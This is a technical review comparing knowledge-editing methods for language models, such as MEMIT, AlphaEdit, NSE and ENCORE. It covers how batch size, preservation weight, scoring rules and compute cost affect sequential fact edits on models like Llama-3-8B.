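The scoring method alone lowers the result by 44 points, before any edits have accumulated. On the full set of 10,467 questions, the strictest test gave 64.9%. The 12-point gap is too large to be sampling error, and Yang and colleagues don't explain it. Either way, MEMIT's usual scores greatly overstate how often an edited model gives a usable answer.

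For the series, they chose 1,000 questions that all three of their models had answered wrongly before editing. With one fact per update, MEMIT's success on Llama-3-8B was zero, and so was its score on unrelated questions. Larger batches helped, and MEMIT did best with all 1,000 facts in one update. Its performance dropped sharply as the batches got smaller. But no setting reached 30%, so even the best schedule left more than 70% of the questions without an acceptable answer. (A form of fine-tuning in the same experiment showed the opposite trend.)

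The strict scoring partly explains why even the best scores were this low. It doesn't explain why single edits failed, because MEMIT also scored zero on them under the usual editing test.

To see how the failure develops, Yang and colleagues divided 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20. They used MEMIT to write one batch at a time into the model and retested all the earlier batches after each update. The first batch initially scored well, but its score fell sharply as they added more batches. Each new batch also tended to start with a lower score than the one before.

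The second decline occurred because the model had become harder to edit. It wasn't forgetting, since no later edits had been made that could overwrite the newest facts. This happened within five updates, much sooner than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where editors without protection for earlier facts typically failed after a few hundred single edits.

### Batches of 10 to 200

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, ran a comparison closer to the original one. They wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 200, 100, 50 and 10, using the same lenient scoring rule as Yoon and colleagues. They mainly wanted to test NSE, an editor designed for sequential editing, but they also ran ordinary MEMIT, which got worse as the batches got smaller, with the steepest decline at a batch size of 10.

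They report this comparison only as charts, but they give exact scores for batches of 100 in their main experiment. These are MEMIT's results after 20 such batches:

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Text variety, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 635 → 437 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 622 → 546 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 627 → 477 |

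The same schedule left Llama-3-8B almost unusable, but most of the edits still worked in the two older models. The best batch size may therefore differ between models, even for the same editor and facts.

In a separate test of general ability, Jiang and colleagues wrote 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. With MEMIT and ROME, performance on six language tasks fell to zero between 1,000 and 2,000 edits. When asked to continue a sentence about the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the Llama-3-8B model edited with MEMIT mostly repeated the word "French".

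Jiang and colleagues showed that MEMIT works better with batches of 200 facts than with batches of 10. They never wrote all 2,000 facts in one update, so their results don't show whether that would work better than batches of 200.

### Five hundred batches of ten

A more recent comparison seems to support smaller batches. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSE, which multiplies the weight matrix by another matrix instead of adding a change to it. Xu, Ma and colleagues compared MOSE with six existing editors, first with 4,000 single edits and then with batches of 10. They concluded that the existing methods cause more severe degradation when they write several facts at each step instead of one.

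However, the second test used 500 batches of 10, which makes 5,000 facts. The total therefore isn't fixed. These are the success rates of the existing editors on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact:

| Editor | 4,000 facts, one at a time | 5,000 facts, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 90.2% | 82.2% |
| PRUNE | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| EMMET | 64.0% | 62.9% |
| RECT | 56.9% | 52.7% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% |
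| ROME | 0% | 0% |

An extra thousand facts could easily explain the drops of one to four points. AlphaEdit's drop of eight points is harder to explain this way, though it lost only one point on Qwen2.5-7B. All four working editors still retained more facts in the second test. AlphaEdit retained about 4,110 of 5,000, compared with about 3,610 of 4,000 in the first.

The comparison is uninformative for MEMIT, the editor at the centre of the disagreement, because MEMIT failed completely in both tests. In the first column, where each update contains one fact, EMMET scored 64% and ROME zero, even though EMMET's formula reduces to ROME's in that case. The difference must come from the implementation or the settings, and the fault in ROME's published code is one possible cause.

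Xu and colleagues used another schedule for the additional results in their appendix, with a batch size of 100 and 100 sequential edits. The total is 10,000 facts if each edit is a batch. None of these tests isolates the effect of batch size.

### Side effects on unrelated tasks

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *“Why” Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing*, tested general ability, which Yoon and colleagues left out. They used MEMIT to edit Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 XL with questions from RealTimeQA, a dataset of news quizzes. They sorted the questions into eight types, such as "who", "where" and "why", and sampled 80 of each. After the edits, they measured average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice science questions.

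With single edits, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell to around 50% after only five edits for every question type, still well above chance (about 25%). With further edits, accuracy fell a second time for every type except "why". This second drop came later with larger batches. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell straight to its lowest level at every batch size.

Pan and colleagues conclude that larger batches can reduce side effects, but their results support only the weaker claim that larger batches delay some of the damage on Llama-2-7B. The study used only 80 questions per type, so it can't show what would happen after thousands of edits. Pan and colleagues also recommend editing questions of the same type together, but they didn't compare such batches with mixed ones.

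### How much of the conflict is real

Three of these studies compared batch sizes for MEMIT on the same model, Llama-3-8B, while holding the total number of facts fixed:

| Study | Total facts | Batch sizes | Layers edited | λ | Best size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 4,096 | 1 to 4,096 | 1 | tuned at size 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,000 | 10 to 200 | 4 to 8 | 15,000 | 200 |
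| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | not stated | not stated | 1,000 |

The best sizes in the first and last rows are nearly the same. Yang and colleagues found it best to edit all 1,000 of their facts in one batch. Yoon and colleagues found that batches of 4,096 facts were too large but batches of 1,024 were not. Both results would follow if MEMIT worked best with about 1,000 facts per update, or if it could handle any number up to some limit above 1,000. Jiang and colleagues tested only batches well below that size and found that larger ones helped.

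The results still differ in two ways. Small batches ruined the model in Yang and colleagues' experiments and nearly did so in Jiang and colleagues', but in Yoon and colleagues' experiments even single edits scored better than one joint update. Results for joint updates also conflict. Yu and colleagues got good scores from a joint MEMIT update of 5,000 CounterFact facts, which suggests that a joint update of about 4,000 facts doesn't have to score badly on Llama-3-8B.

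### Preservation weight

An unsuitable λ could explain why the joint update performed badly in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. At a fixed λ, splitting the facts into several updates has much the same effect as lowering λ in a joint update, because the penalty in each update applies only to that update's own change.

A simplified case gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the facts share one component, so that every edit pushes the output in the same direction towards the same target. Let n be the number of facts and s the size of the shared key component, measured as before by kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A joint MEMIT update then writes ns/(λ + ns) of the wanted change. In T equal batches, each update leaves a fraction λ/(λ + ns/T) of the remaining gap, so the share written is

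$$1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + ns/T}\right)^T$$

If ns equals λ, 4,096 facts give these results:

| Batch size | Updates | Share of the change written | λ that would give the same share in one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.500 | λ |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.590 | 0.69λ |
| 256 | 16 | 0.621 | 0.61λ |
| 64 | 64 | 0.629 | 0.59λ |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.632 | 0.58λ |

Most of the gain comes from splitting the facts into four batches instead of one. Splitting them further adds little to this component, but each additional batch is another chance to damage earlier edits. This trade-off should favor an intermediate batch size.

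The table is an illustration, since real facts share only part of their keys and have different targets. But the tuning results show the expected pattern. When Yoon and colleagues lowered λ from 100,000 to 50,000 at a batch size of 1,024, efficacy and paraphrase scores rose by about ten points and the neighbourhood score fell by seven. The scores moved in the same directions when they replaced one batch of 4,096 with smaller batches. A joint update with a lower λ might therefore have matched the series of smaller batches.

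They didn't test this, since they varied λ at only one batch size. The explanation also applies only to MEMIT. If EMMET's updates were exact, as its λ of zero suggests, they left no shortfall for later updates to make up, so something else, such as the pairs of facts about one subject, must explain why 4,096 was too many for EMMET.

### Layers and total number of facts

Yoon and colleagues edited only one layer. A decline between 1,024 and 4,096 facts would fit the limits of 256 to 4,096 facts that Gupta and colleagues found for one-layer MEMIT on other models. But editing several layers didn't raise the limit on Llama-2-7B, the closest of those models to Llama-3-8B, so it is uncertain whether editing more layers would have helped.

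The choice of layer may matter as much as the number of layers. Yoon and colleagues chose layer 1 because it gave the best results for single edits, each on a fresh copy of the model. It might not be the best layer for thousands of facts, because the keys of different subjects may overlap more in an early layer than in a later one. Yoon and colleagues didn't repeat the layer search or the batch comparison with larger sets of facts.

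The studies also differ in the total number of facts. If the absolute size of the batch matters, the best size should stay near 1,000 as the total changes, but if the number of updates matters, it should grow with the total. None of the three studies repeats its comparison with totals large enough to distinguish these cases. Yang and colleagues used several totals, but only up to 1,000 facts, where Yoon and colleagues would also expect a single batch to do well.

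### Scoring

The scoring rule can't explain why small batches failed. MEMIT also got worse with smaller batches in tests by Jiang and colleagues, who used the same rule as Yoon and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that single edits had a success rate of zero under both of their scoring systems.

The CounterFact rule could explain why small batches didn't appear to fail for Yoon and colleagues. Under this rule, a broken model passes about half the time by chance, while a working model that has learned few of the edits can pass less often.

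Two sets of results for Llama-3-8B show how misleading this can be:

| Edited model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Composite | Text variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 facts in one batch, λ = 500,000 (Yoon and colleagues) | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 | 617 |
| 2,000 facts in 20 batches, λ = 15,000 (Jiang and colleagues) | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 437 |

The composite in the second row is the harmonic mean of its three scores. The second model has the higher composite even though it repeats "French". The first model writes normally and keeps similar facts unchanged, but more than half of its edits failed.

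The joint update of 4,096 facts had a low composite score and a relatively good neighbourhood score, the pattern in the first row. It could have written each edit too weakly but damaged the model least of all the runs in the comparison. This is speculation, but tests of general ability would have shown whether it is true.

### Starting each update from the current weights

The best-supported explanation for why small batches fail is that ordinary MEMIT protects neither the model's original outputs nor the earlier edits. Editing the same number of facts in smaller batches takes more updates, and damage can accumulate with each one.

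The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, support this. With update rules that protect earlier edits, a series of 20 batches scored almost the same as one joint update, and models still worked after 10,000 single edits. Batch size therefore matters much less when the editor takes earlier edits into account.

Searching for the target values on the current model is a second source of drift. Jiang and colleagues tested the alternative as part of NSE, which searches on the original model. They wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100 with each kind of target:

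| Model, source of targets | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Text variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original model | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 | 633 |
| Llama-3-8B, current model | 98.9 | 91.2 | 76.6 | 626 |
| GPT-J, original model | 99.6 | 91.9 | 79.0 | 620 |
| GPT-J, current model | 99.7 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 615 |
| GPT-2 XL, original model | 96.8 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 623 |
| GPT-2 XL, current model | 96.9 | 90.1 | 61.7 | 531 |

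Targets computed on the current model produced stronger edits than targets computed on the original model, especially for rewordings, but did more harm to neighbouring facts. Yoon and colleagues found the same difference between a series of updates and a joint update. A joint update computes all its targets on the original model, while a series of ordinary MEMIT updates computes each batch's targets on the model left by the previous update. Part of the apparent advantage of smaller batches may therefore come from the model used to compute the targets. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of target at only one batch size and within their own editor, so the size of the effect for ordinary MEMIT is unknown.

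When a very large batch does badly, the more likely causes are a poorly chosen λ, the limit of a single layer, or facts whose targets conflict, since neither kind of drift explains the poor performance.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for conflicting targets. In an appendix experiment, they wrote 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B, each set in one joint update. As the batch grew, MEMIT's performance generally declined faster than that of a version that planned the targets of related facts together. Both used the same weight update, so the better targets must account for the difference. But they tested facts along with their related facts, which may conflict more often than facts sampled at random from CounterFact.

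The same appendix also has series of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 single edits. Three of these totals also appear in the joint schedule, so joint and single edits could be compared directly. Huang and colleagues discuss the two schedules separately and don't compare them.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time. It could start with Llama-3-8B and the same 4,096 CounterFact facts, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and several random orders.

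The baseline would edit one layer with the batch-equivalent rule and take all keys and targets from the original model. In theory, every batch size then gives the same weights. Any difference beyond rounding error would reveal a mistake in the code, so the baseline also checks the experiment itself. The later runs would each change one part:

| Change from the baseline | What a new effect of batch size would show |
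|---|---|
| Ordinary MEMIT update, without protection for earlier edits | The cost or benefit of starting from the current weights |
| Targets from the current model | The effect of recomputing targets |
| Layers 4 to 8 instead of one layer | The effect of spreading the change |
| Facts with shared subjects removed | The effect of conflicting requests |

For the ordinary MEMIT update, the researchers would have to choose λ separately for each batch size, using facts held out from the final test. It would be even better to test a range of λ values and plot efficacy against the neighbourhood score for each batch size. If the curves coincide, splitting the facts only acts like a change in λ, and a joint update can reach the same results. If the curve for batches of 1,024 lies above the one for 4,096, smaller batches have a real advantage.

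The total number of facts should vary as well. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) treats batch size and the number of updates as separate choices, but with a fixed total they can't vary separately, because halving the batch size doubles the number of updates. Runs with totals of 1,024 and 16,384 facts would help separate their effects. The best batch size would stay the same across totals if the size of an update matters, and would change with the total if the number of updates matters more.

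After the last update, each model should be tested on all the facts and on general ability. The test of the facts should include free generation as well as the CounterFact scores, so that a broken model can't pass by chance. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends this combination, with tests at several batch sizes and side effects on general tasks measured at each one.

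Much of this would be feasible. Jiang and colleagues measured about 5.5 seconds per MEMIT edit for Llama-3-8B on one A40 graphics card, so 4,096 facts take a little over six hours. When the targets come from the original model, researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every batch size, order and λ that edits the same layers. Runs that recompute the targets from the current model take the most time, because each one has to repeat the search for all 4,096 facts.

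## Methods built for successive batches, and what they cost

Ordinary MEMIT keeps no record of earlier batches except the edited weights. AlphaEdit and NSE also keep the keys of earlier edits, and NSE keeps a copy of the original weights too. ENCORE, MOSE and the methods that trim each update keep no such record. They try to make each update less harmful, so that the model can be edited more times before it fails.

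### AlphaEdit: a projection and a record of earlier keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces MEMIT's preservation penalty with a restriction on which part of a key an update can act on. Ordinary keys have large components along the eigenvectors of C₀ with large eigenvalues, and almost none along those with eigenvalues near zero. If U holds the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01, the projection is P = UUᵀ. Every update has the form ΔP, so it acts only on the part of a key that lies along the eigenvectors in U. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so the method uses a threshold and its protection is only approximate.

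With K_p holding the keys of all earlier batches, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K - V\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

The first term writes the new facts, the second protects earlier edits and the third keeps the update small. The solution is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

P doesn't depend on the edits, so the editor computes it once per model. After each batch, the editor adds the new KKᵀ to K_pK_pᵀ, which stays the same size however many facts it covers.

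Suppose ordinary keys all point along (1, 0), so P keeps only the second component. For a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) and a residual of 1, the update is (0, 0.49). It leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged and writes 39% of the residual. Without the third term, the update would be (0, 1.25) and write the full residual. Facts whose keys resemble ordinary ones are harder to edit. A full edit for the key (0.99, 0.14) needs a weight change of about 7, and no permitted update can edit a fact whose key is (1, 0).

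Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 facts in 20 batches of 100. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with those of Jiang and colleagues for NSE under the same conditions:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Text variety | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635 | 37.0 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 | 34.6 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 418 | 24.8 |
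| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 527 | 86.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 | 94.5 |
| NSE | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 | 633 | 62.3 |

AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT is large, but the projection may not be the main reason. Fang and colleagues give a MEMIT formula for sequential editing that includes the keys of earlier edits. However, their MEMIT scores are identical to those Jiang and colleagues published for the ordinary version, so the baseline probably ran without those keys. If so, AlphaEdit differs from the baseline in both the projection and the record of earlier edits. Wang and colleagues found that MEMIT with such a record does almost as well in 20 batches as in one joint update, which suggests that the record accounts for much of AlphaEdit's gain.

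AlphaEdit's gain over MEMIT also depends on the model. On GPT-J, efficacy rose only from 98.6 to 99.8, while the score on neighbouring facts rose from 63.6 to 75.5.

### How long AlphaEdit's protection lasts

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the main test with the published code. On Llama-3-8B they obtained 99.3 for efficacy, 93.4 for paraphrases and 69.0 for neighbours, all close to the original scores. Their edited model scored 569 for text variety, compared with 622 in the original paper, but their unedited model also scored 569, compared with 635. The gap therefore seems to come from how they computed the measure and not from damage to the model.

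They then continued to 10,000 facts, testing the model after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 facts, the most that the original paper had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavy editing also lowered scores on BoolQ (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and XSTest (refusing the right requests). Results on newer models were uneven. On the small Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 edits reached an efficacy of 91.7 but reduced the neighbourhood score from 85.1 to 60.0.

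Gupta and colleagues, who designed ENCORE, also used AlphaEdit to edit 10,000 facts in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell to 72.7 and its neighbourhood score to 52.9.

The decline more likely comes from the way ordinary AlphaEdit computes its residuals and targets as the series goes on than from a lack of room for new edits. The projection leaves a fixed number of free directions, which edits could gradually use up. But the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit also works within such a projection, and it had room for 10,000 facts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it still had a success rate of 92.5% after 10,000 single edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

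Studies also disagree about how well AlphaEdit works one fact at a time. Liu and colleagues found that it failed after about 2,000 single edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Xu and colleagues measured 90.2% success after 4,000 on Llama-3-8B. The models are variants of each other, and the implementations may differ, but nobody has traced the cause.

### NSE: original weights and selected neurons

NSE (Neuron-level Sequential Editing) searches for every target on the original model, so drift in the edited weights can't affect the targets. This requires storing only the original versions of the matrices it edits. NSE also adds the keys of each finished batch to C₀, which protects earlier edits in the same way as other preserved knowledge.

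NSE's second step limits which weights can change. Each component of a key is the activation of one neuron. NSE ranks the neurons by the absolute value of their activations and selects the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. It then solves MEMIT's least-squares problem for only the corresponding columns of W. With the key (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and a share of 80%, it selects the first two neurons.

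For a batch, NSE adds the activations of all the facts before ranking the neurons. If a second fact has the key (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5), the totals are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and reaching 80% now takes three of the four neurons. NSE should therefore select a larger share of the neurons as batches become larger and more varied.

Jiang and colleagues' published formula for this step subtracts only the selected neurons' output from the target. Taken literally, it would make the selected neurons produce the whole target, and the other neurons' output would be added to that. Their code presumably subtracts the full output.

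After each pass through the layers, NSE measures how far each fact's vector at the last edited layer is from its target. It re-edits the facts that are off by more than a set threshold as a new, smaller batch, and repeats this until every fact is within the threshold or it reaches a limit on the number of passes. A nominal batch of 100 facts can therefore involve several updates.

On Llama-3-8B, NSE preserved neighbouring facts much better than AlphaEdit (87.7 against 67.9), but its edits worked less well on reworded prompts and its ZsRE efficacy was 32 points lower. Its ZsRE efficacy on GPT-J was 96.9, so the low ZsRE score doesn't hold for every model. After NSE had edited 3,000 facts in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B still performed about as well as the unedited model on six language tasks.

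Jiang and colleagues removed the steps one at a time. Searching on the current model instead of the original one had the largest effect, as described earlier. Removing the other two changed much less:

| Model | Without neuron selection: efficacy / paraphrase / neighbourhood | Without repeated passes: efficacy / paraphrase / neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.1 / −1.3 / +0.0 | −0.5 / −1.5 / −0.1 |
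| GPT-J | −0.1 / −0.4 / +0.1 | −0.9 / −1.3 / −1.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.5 / −2.6 / +1.0 | −1.1 / −1.4 / −0.2 |

On Llama-3-8B, NSE's efficacy stays above 95 after each of these removals, while MEMIT's is 65.7. The remaining difference between the two methods is NSE's record of earlier keys, which the ablation leaves in place. Like the AlphaEdit results, this suggests that the record explains the higher efficacy, although the three steps might partly compensate for one another when only one is removed.

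### ENCORE: weaker targets and a penalty on weight growth

ENCORE (Early stopping and Norm-Constrained Robust knowledge Editing) builds on the observation that editing methods give new facts unnaturally high probabilities. The unedited Llama-3-8B gave facts it could already recall an average probability of 0.49, while newly edited facts averaged 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET.

Gupta and colleagues therefore stop the search for a value as soon as the new answer is the model's most probable output in all the contexts used for the search. More steps would only raise the probability of an answer the model already gives. With early stopping, the average probability fell to 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.61 for EMMET.

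ENCORE's other change is a penalty on the size of the weight change, which adds one term to the matrix in MEMIT's formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{ENCORE}} = R K^\top\left(\lambda C_0 + KK^\top + \lambda_n I\right)^{-1}$$

MEMIT can make very large changes in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, because C₀ hardly penalises them. ENCORE's new term sets a minimum penalty in every direction. For example, take a single key of length 1 along an eigenvector of λC₀. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, MEMIT writes 99% of the residual, but adding the new term with λₙ = 1 reduces the share to 50%. If the eigenvalue is 10, the share falls only from 9.1% to 8.3%. ENCORE therefore discourages large changes in the same directions that AlphaEdit restricts its updates to.

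Gupta and colleagues define the penalty relative to the original weights. Starting each batch from those weights would erase the previous batches, so the formula must use the current weights when batches are applied in succession. The penalty then limits the change made by each batch but not the total drift, and nothing in the formula protects earlier edits.

They tested the parts of ENCORE on Llama-3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact facts in 100 batches of 100:

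| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Composite | Text variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 524 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 61.9 | 466 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 | 72.8 | 565 |
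| EMMET | 85.0 | 75.1 | 49.1 | 66.0 | 567 |
| EMMET with early stopping | 93.0 | 86.1 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 565 |

The norm penalty preserves most of the edits but leaves the generated text as repetitive as MEMIT's. Early stopping fixes much of this problem. Together they also keep the edited layers from dominating the model. In the unedited Llama-3-8B, layer 8 contributes about 1% of the total size of the vectors that the layers add together. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, while with ENCORE the distribution across layers stayed close to the original.

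EMMET with early stopping has a slightly higher composite editing score than ENCORE on Llama-3-8B and on Llama-2-7B (77.4 against 76.0). The better argument for ENCORE is that it kept general ability near its original level on six language tasks throughout the series of edits.

### BLUE and MOSE: other layers, another kind of update

BLUE (Boundary Layer Update), the method by Li and colleagues described earlier, edits only the first and last layers of the usual range. They argue that the errors from spreading a change over all the layers grow with the length of the series as well as with the batch size. BLUE works with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and similar editors because it doesn't change their formulas for a single matrix. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of about 36% in series of batches on three models.

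MOSE, by Xu and colleagues, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The new matrix QW has the same norm as W, so the norm stays constant however many updates follow. Xu and colleagues report that MOSE's editing scores were about 12% better than existing methods' and that the edited models kept about 96% of their general ability.

A constant norm doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its knowledge, since a 90-degree rotation preserves the norm but turns every output at right angles to its old direction. Q must therefore leave preserved outputs nearly unchanged while moving the outputs for the edited keys. If Q multiplies W from the left, it also can't change the length of any output, so when a target and the current output differ in length, Q can match only the target's direction.

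Average percentage gains like these are hard to compare. When the baseline fails over a series of edits, almost any editor that still works shows a large gain. Fang and colleagues also report an average gain of 36.7%, although the efficacy score on GPT-J had less than two points of room to improve.

### Corrections applied after each update

AdaEdit and SPHERE, like RECT and PRUNE, trim an update that another editing method has computed. AdaEdit splits the update into its singular components, which are the independent directions in which it acts, and drops the weak ones. SPHERE removes the part of the update that lies in the main directions of the weight matrix.

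None of the four methods records which facts the editor wrote earlier. They can help in a short series, as when RECT raised MEMIT's ZsRE efficacy from 34.6 to 86.1 in the 20-batch test on Llama-3-8B. But they can also do harm. On GPT-J, adding PRUNE lowered MEMIT's ZsRE efficacy from 94.9 to 0.15.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2026) introduces SPHERE and reports an average gain in editing performance of about 16% over the best competing method, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

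The trimming experiment by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, covered all four corrections. Without protection for earlier edits, the corrections let AlphaEdit make only a few hundred more single edits. In the normal version of AlphaEdit, which has that protection, stronger trimming preserved neighbouring facts better but gradually reduced success on the edits.

Making each update smaller brings a limited gain. If a correction halves every update and the damage from successive updates adds up, an editor that fails after 300 updates would instead fail after 600. The damage still accumulates in the same way, only more slowly, and each new fact is written more weakly.

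Liu and colleagues describe their projection as removing the directions in which the weight matrix is weakest, which is the opposite of SPHERE's design. This may be an error in the description, but if their code does the same, the test result doesn't apply to SPHERE.

### What tests in batches of 100 leave open

Fang and colleagues fixed the batch size at 100 in their main comparison, and Gupta and colleagues adopted the same setting for ENCORE, as did Suresh and Hariharan. Liu and colleagues used a batch size of one. Jiang and colleagues varied the batch size from 10 to 200 for NSE while keeping the total number of edits constant. Xu and colleagues used several batch sizes for MOSE but also changed the total.

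The ENCORE test wrote 10,000 facts in batches of 100, which takes only 100 updates. Unprotected editors typically lasted for a few hundred updates in the single-edit tests by Liu and colleagues, so the ENCORE result doesn't show that the method would work for 10,000 updates. It is a demanding test of how many facts a model can hold, though, because each update is larger and MEMIT failed under the same conditions.

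EMMET does not protect earlier edits, yet its efficacy was 85.0 after 10,000 facts in batches of 100. With one fact per update, it deteriorated within a few hundred facts. Anyone who plans to apply corrections one by one should therefore look for a test with one fact per update.

### Computing time

Most of the computation in editing a fact goes into searching for the value and computing the weight update. The search takes about the same work per fact under any schedule. The update usually involves inverting a large matrix for each edited layer, but a batch needs only one inversion per layer, however many facts it contains.

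Liu and colleagues timed 10,000 single edits on Llama-3-8B with an A6000 graphics card:

| Editor | Hours |
|---|---|
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 9 |
| EMMET | 15 |
| MEMIT | 16 |
| RECT | 16 |
| AlphaEdit | 18 |
| PRUNE | 28 |

Finding the keys and values took about 8 of these hours, or 2.9 seconds per fact. The inversions for five layers took about 3 seconds per update. From these two figures, one can estimate MEMIT's total time for the same 10,000 facts at other batch sizes:

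| Batch size | Inversions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 hours | 16.3 hours |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 8.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.0 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 seconds | 8.0 hours |

Batches of ten edits provide most of the time savings. Batches larger than 100 save almost no additional time, so they are only worth using if they produce a better model.

The 9-hour figure for the batch-equivalent editor is for its fully recursive version, which loses accuracy to rounding errors. The version that matches the joint update exactly should take about as long as ordinary MEMIT.

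Ordinary MEMIT also doesn't have to be as slow as it is in this comparison. The identity that connects MEMIT with EMMET lets the editor invert C₀ once and then invert only a matrix with one row per fact, which is a single number when editing one fact. The 8 hours of inversions come from the way MEMIT is usually coded.

Once the inversions take little time, only a shorter search can save much more. ENCORE's early stopping reduced MEMIT's time on Llama-3-8B from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds per edit and AlphaEdit's from 9.4 to 3.4. BLUE requires more searching because it needs two targets per fact. If the two searches take equally long, BLUE would nearly double the time per fact in large batches, even though it inverts fewer matrices.

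### Memory and preparation

Editors that protect earlier edits don't need more memory as the series grows, because they store sums over keys. In Llama-3-8B, a matrix with one row and column per key component takes about 0.8 GB in float32, and the edited weight matrix takes about 0.2 GB. The methods' formulas imply these amounts for each edited layer, apart from the current weights:

| Editor | What it stores | Memory per layer |
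|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, ENCORE | C₀ | 0.8 GB |
| NSE | C₀ with earlier keys added, original weights | 1.0 GB |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | one inverse, original weights | 1.0 GB |
| AlphaEdit | P, sum over earlier keys | 1.6 GB |

The batch-equivalent editor needs 1 GB more memory than MEMIT for five layers, which Liu and colleagues compare with the 32 GB needed to load the model. AlphaEdit's extra 4 GB is also small compared with that.

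Preparing C₀ can take longer than the edits themselves. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (ACL 2025, short paper) reports that this step takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B on one graphics card. MEMIT's original recipe runs the model over about 44 million tokens for each edited layer. At 2.9 seconds per fact, 40 hours is enough time to find the values for about 50,000 facts.

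The paper proposes using less than 0.3% of the 44 million tokens, which cuts the preparation to minutes. C₀ is invertible only if the sample provides at least as many independent keys as a key has components, which is 11,008 for Llama-2-7B. A 0.3% sample contains about 132,000 tokens, roughly twelve times that minimum.

The paper argues this for ROME, MEMIT and EMMET. AlphaEdit may need more care because it treats directions that are rare in the sample as free to change. A small sample can miss a direction that ordinary text uses, and the projection would then not protect it.

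These editors keep using the original C₀ throughout the series, so they need the preparation only once per model. It therefore favours no particular batch size, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to correct only a few facts.

### The cost of waiting

Benchmarks supply all the facts at the start, but in use, corrections arrive over time, and a wrong fact stays wrong until the editor applies the next batch. If corrections arrive at a steady rate of *a* corrections per day and the editor waits for *b* of them, the first one waits (*b* − 1)/*a* days and the average wait is half of that.

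At 20 corrections a day, a batch of 100 delays the first correction by about five days and the average one by two and a half. For a batch of 1,000, the average delay is 25 days. With the usual MEMIT code, waiting for 100 facts saves about 3 seconds of computing per fact, which isn't worth days of wrong answers unless smaller batches would damage the model.

One way to limit the wait is to run the editor on a fixed schedule. In this example, a nightly run would write about 20 facts at a time, and no correction would wait longer than a day. If the target values come from the original model, the editor can search for each one as soon as its correction arrives and leave only the weight update for the night.

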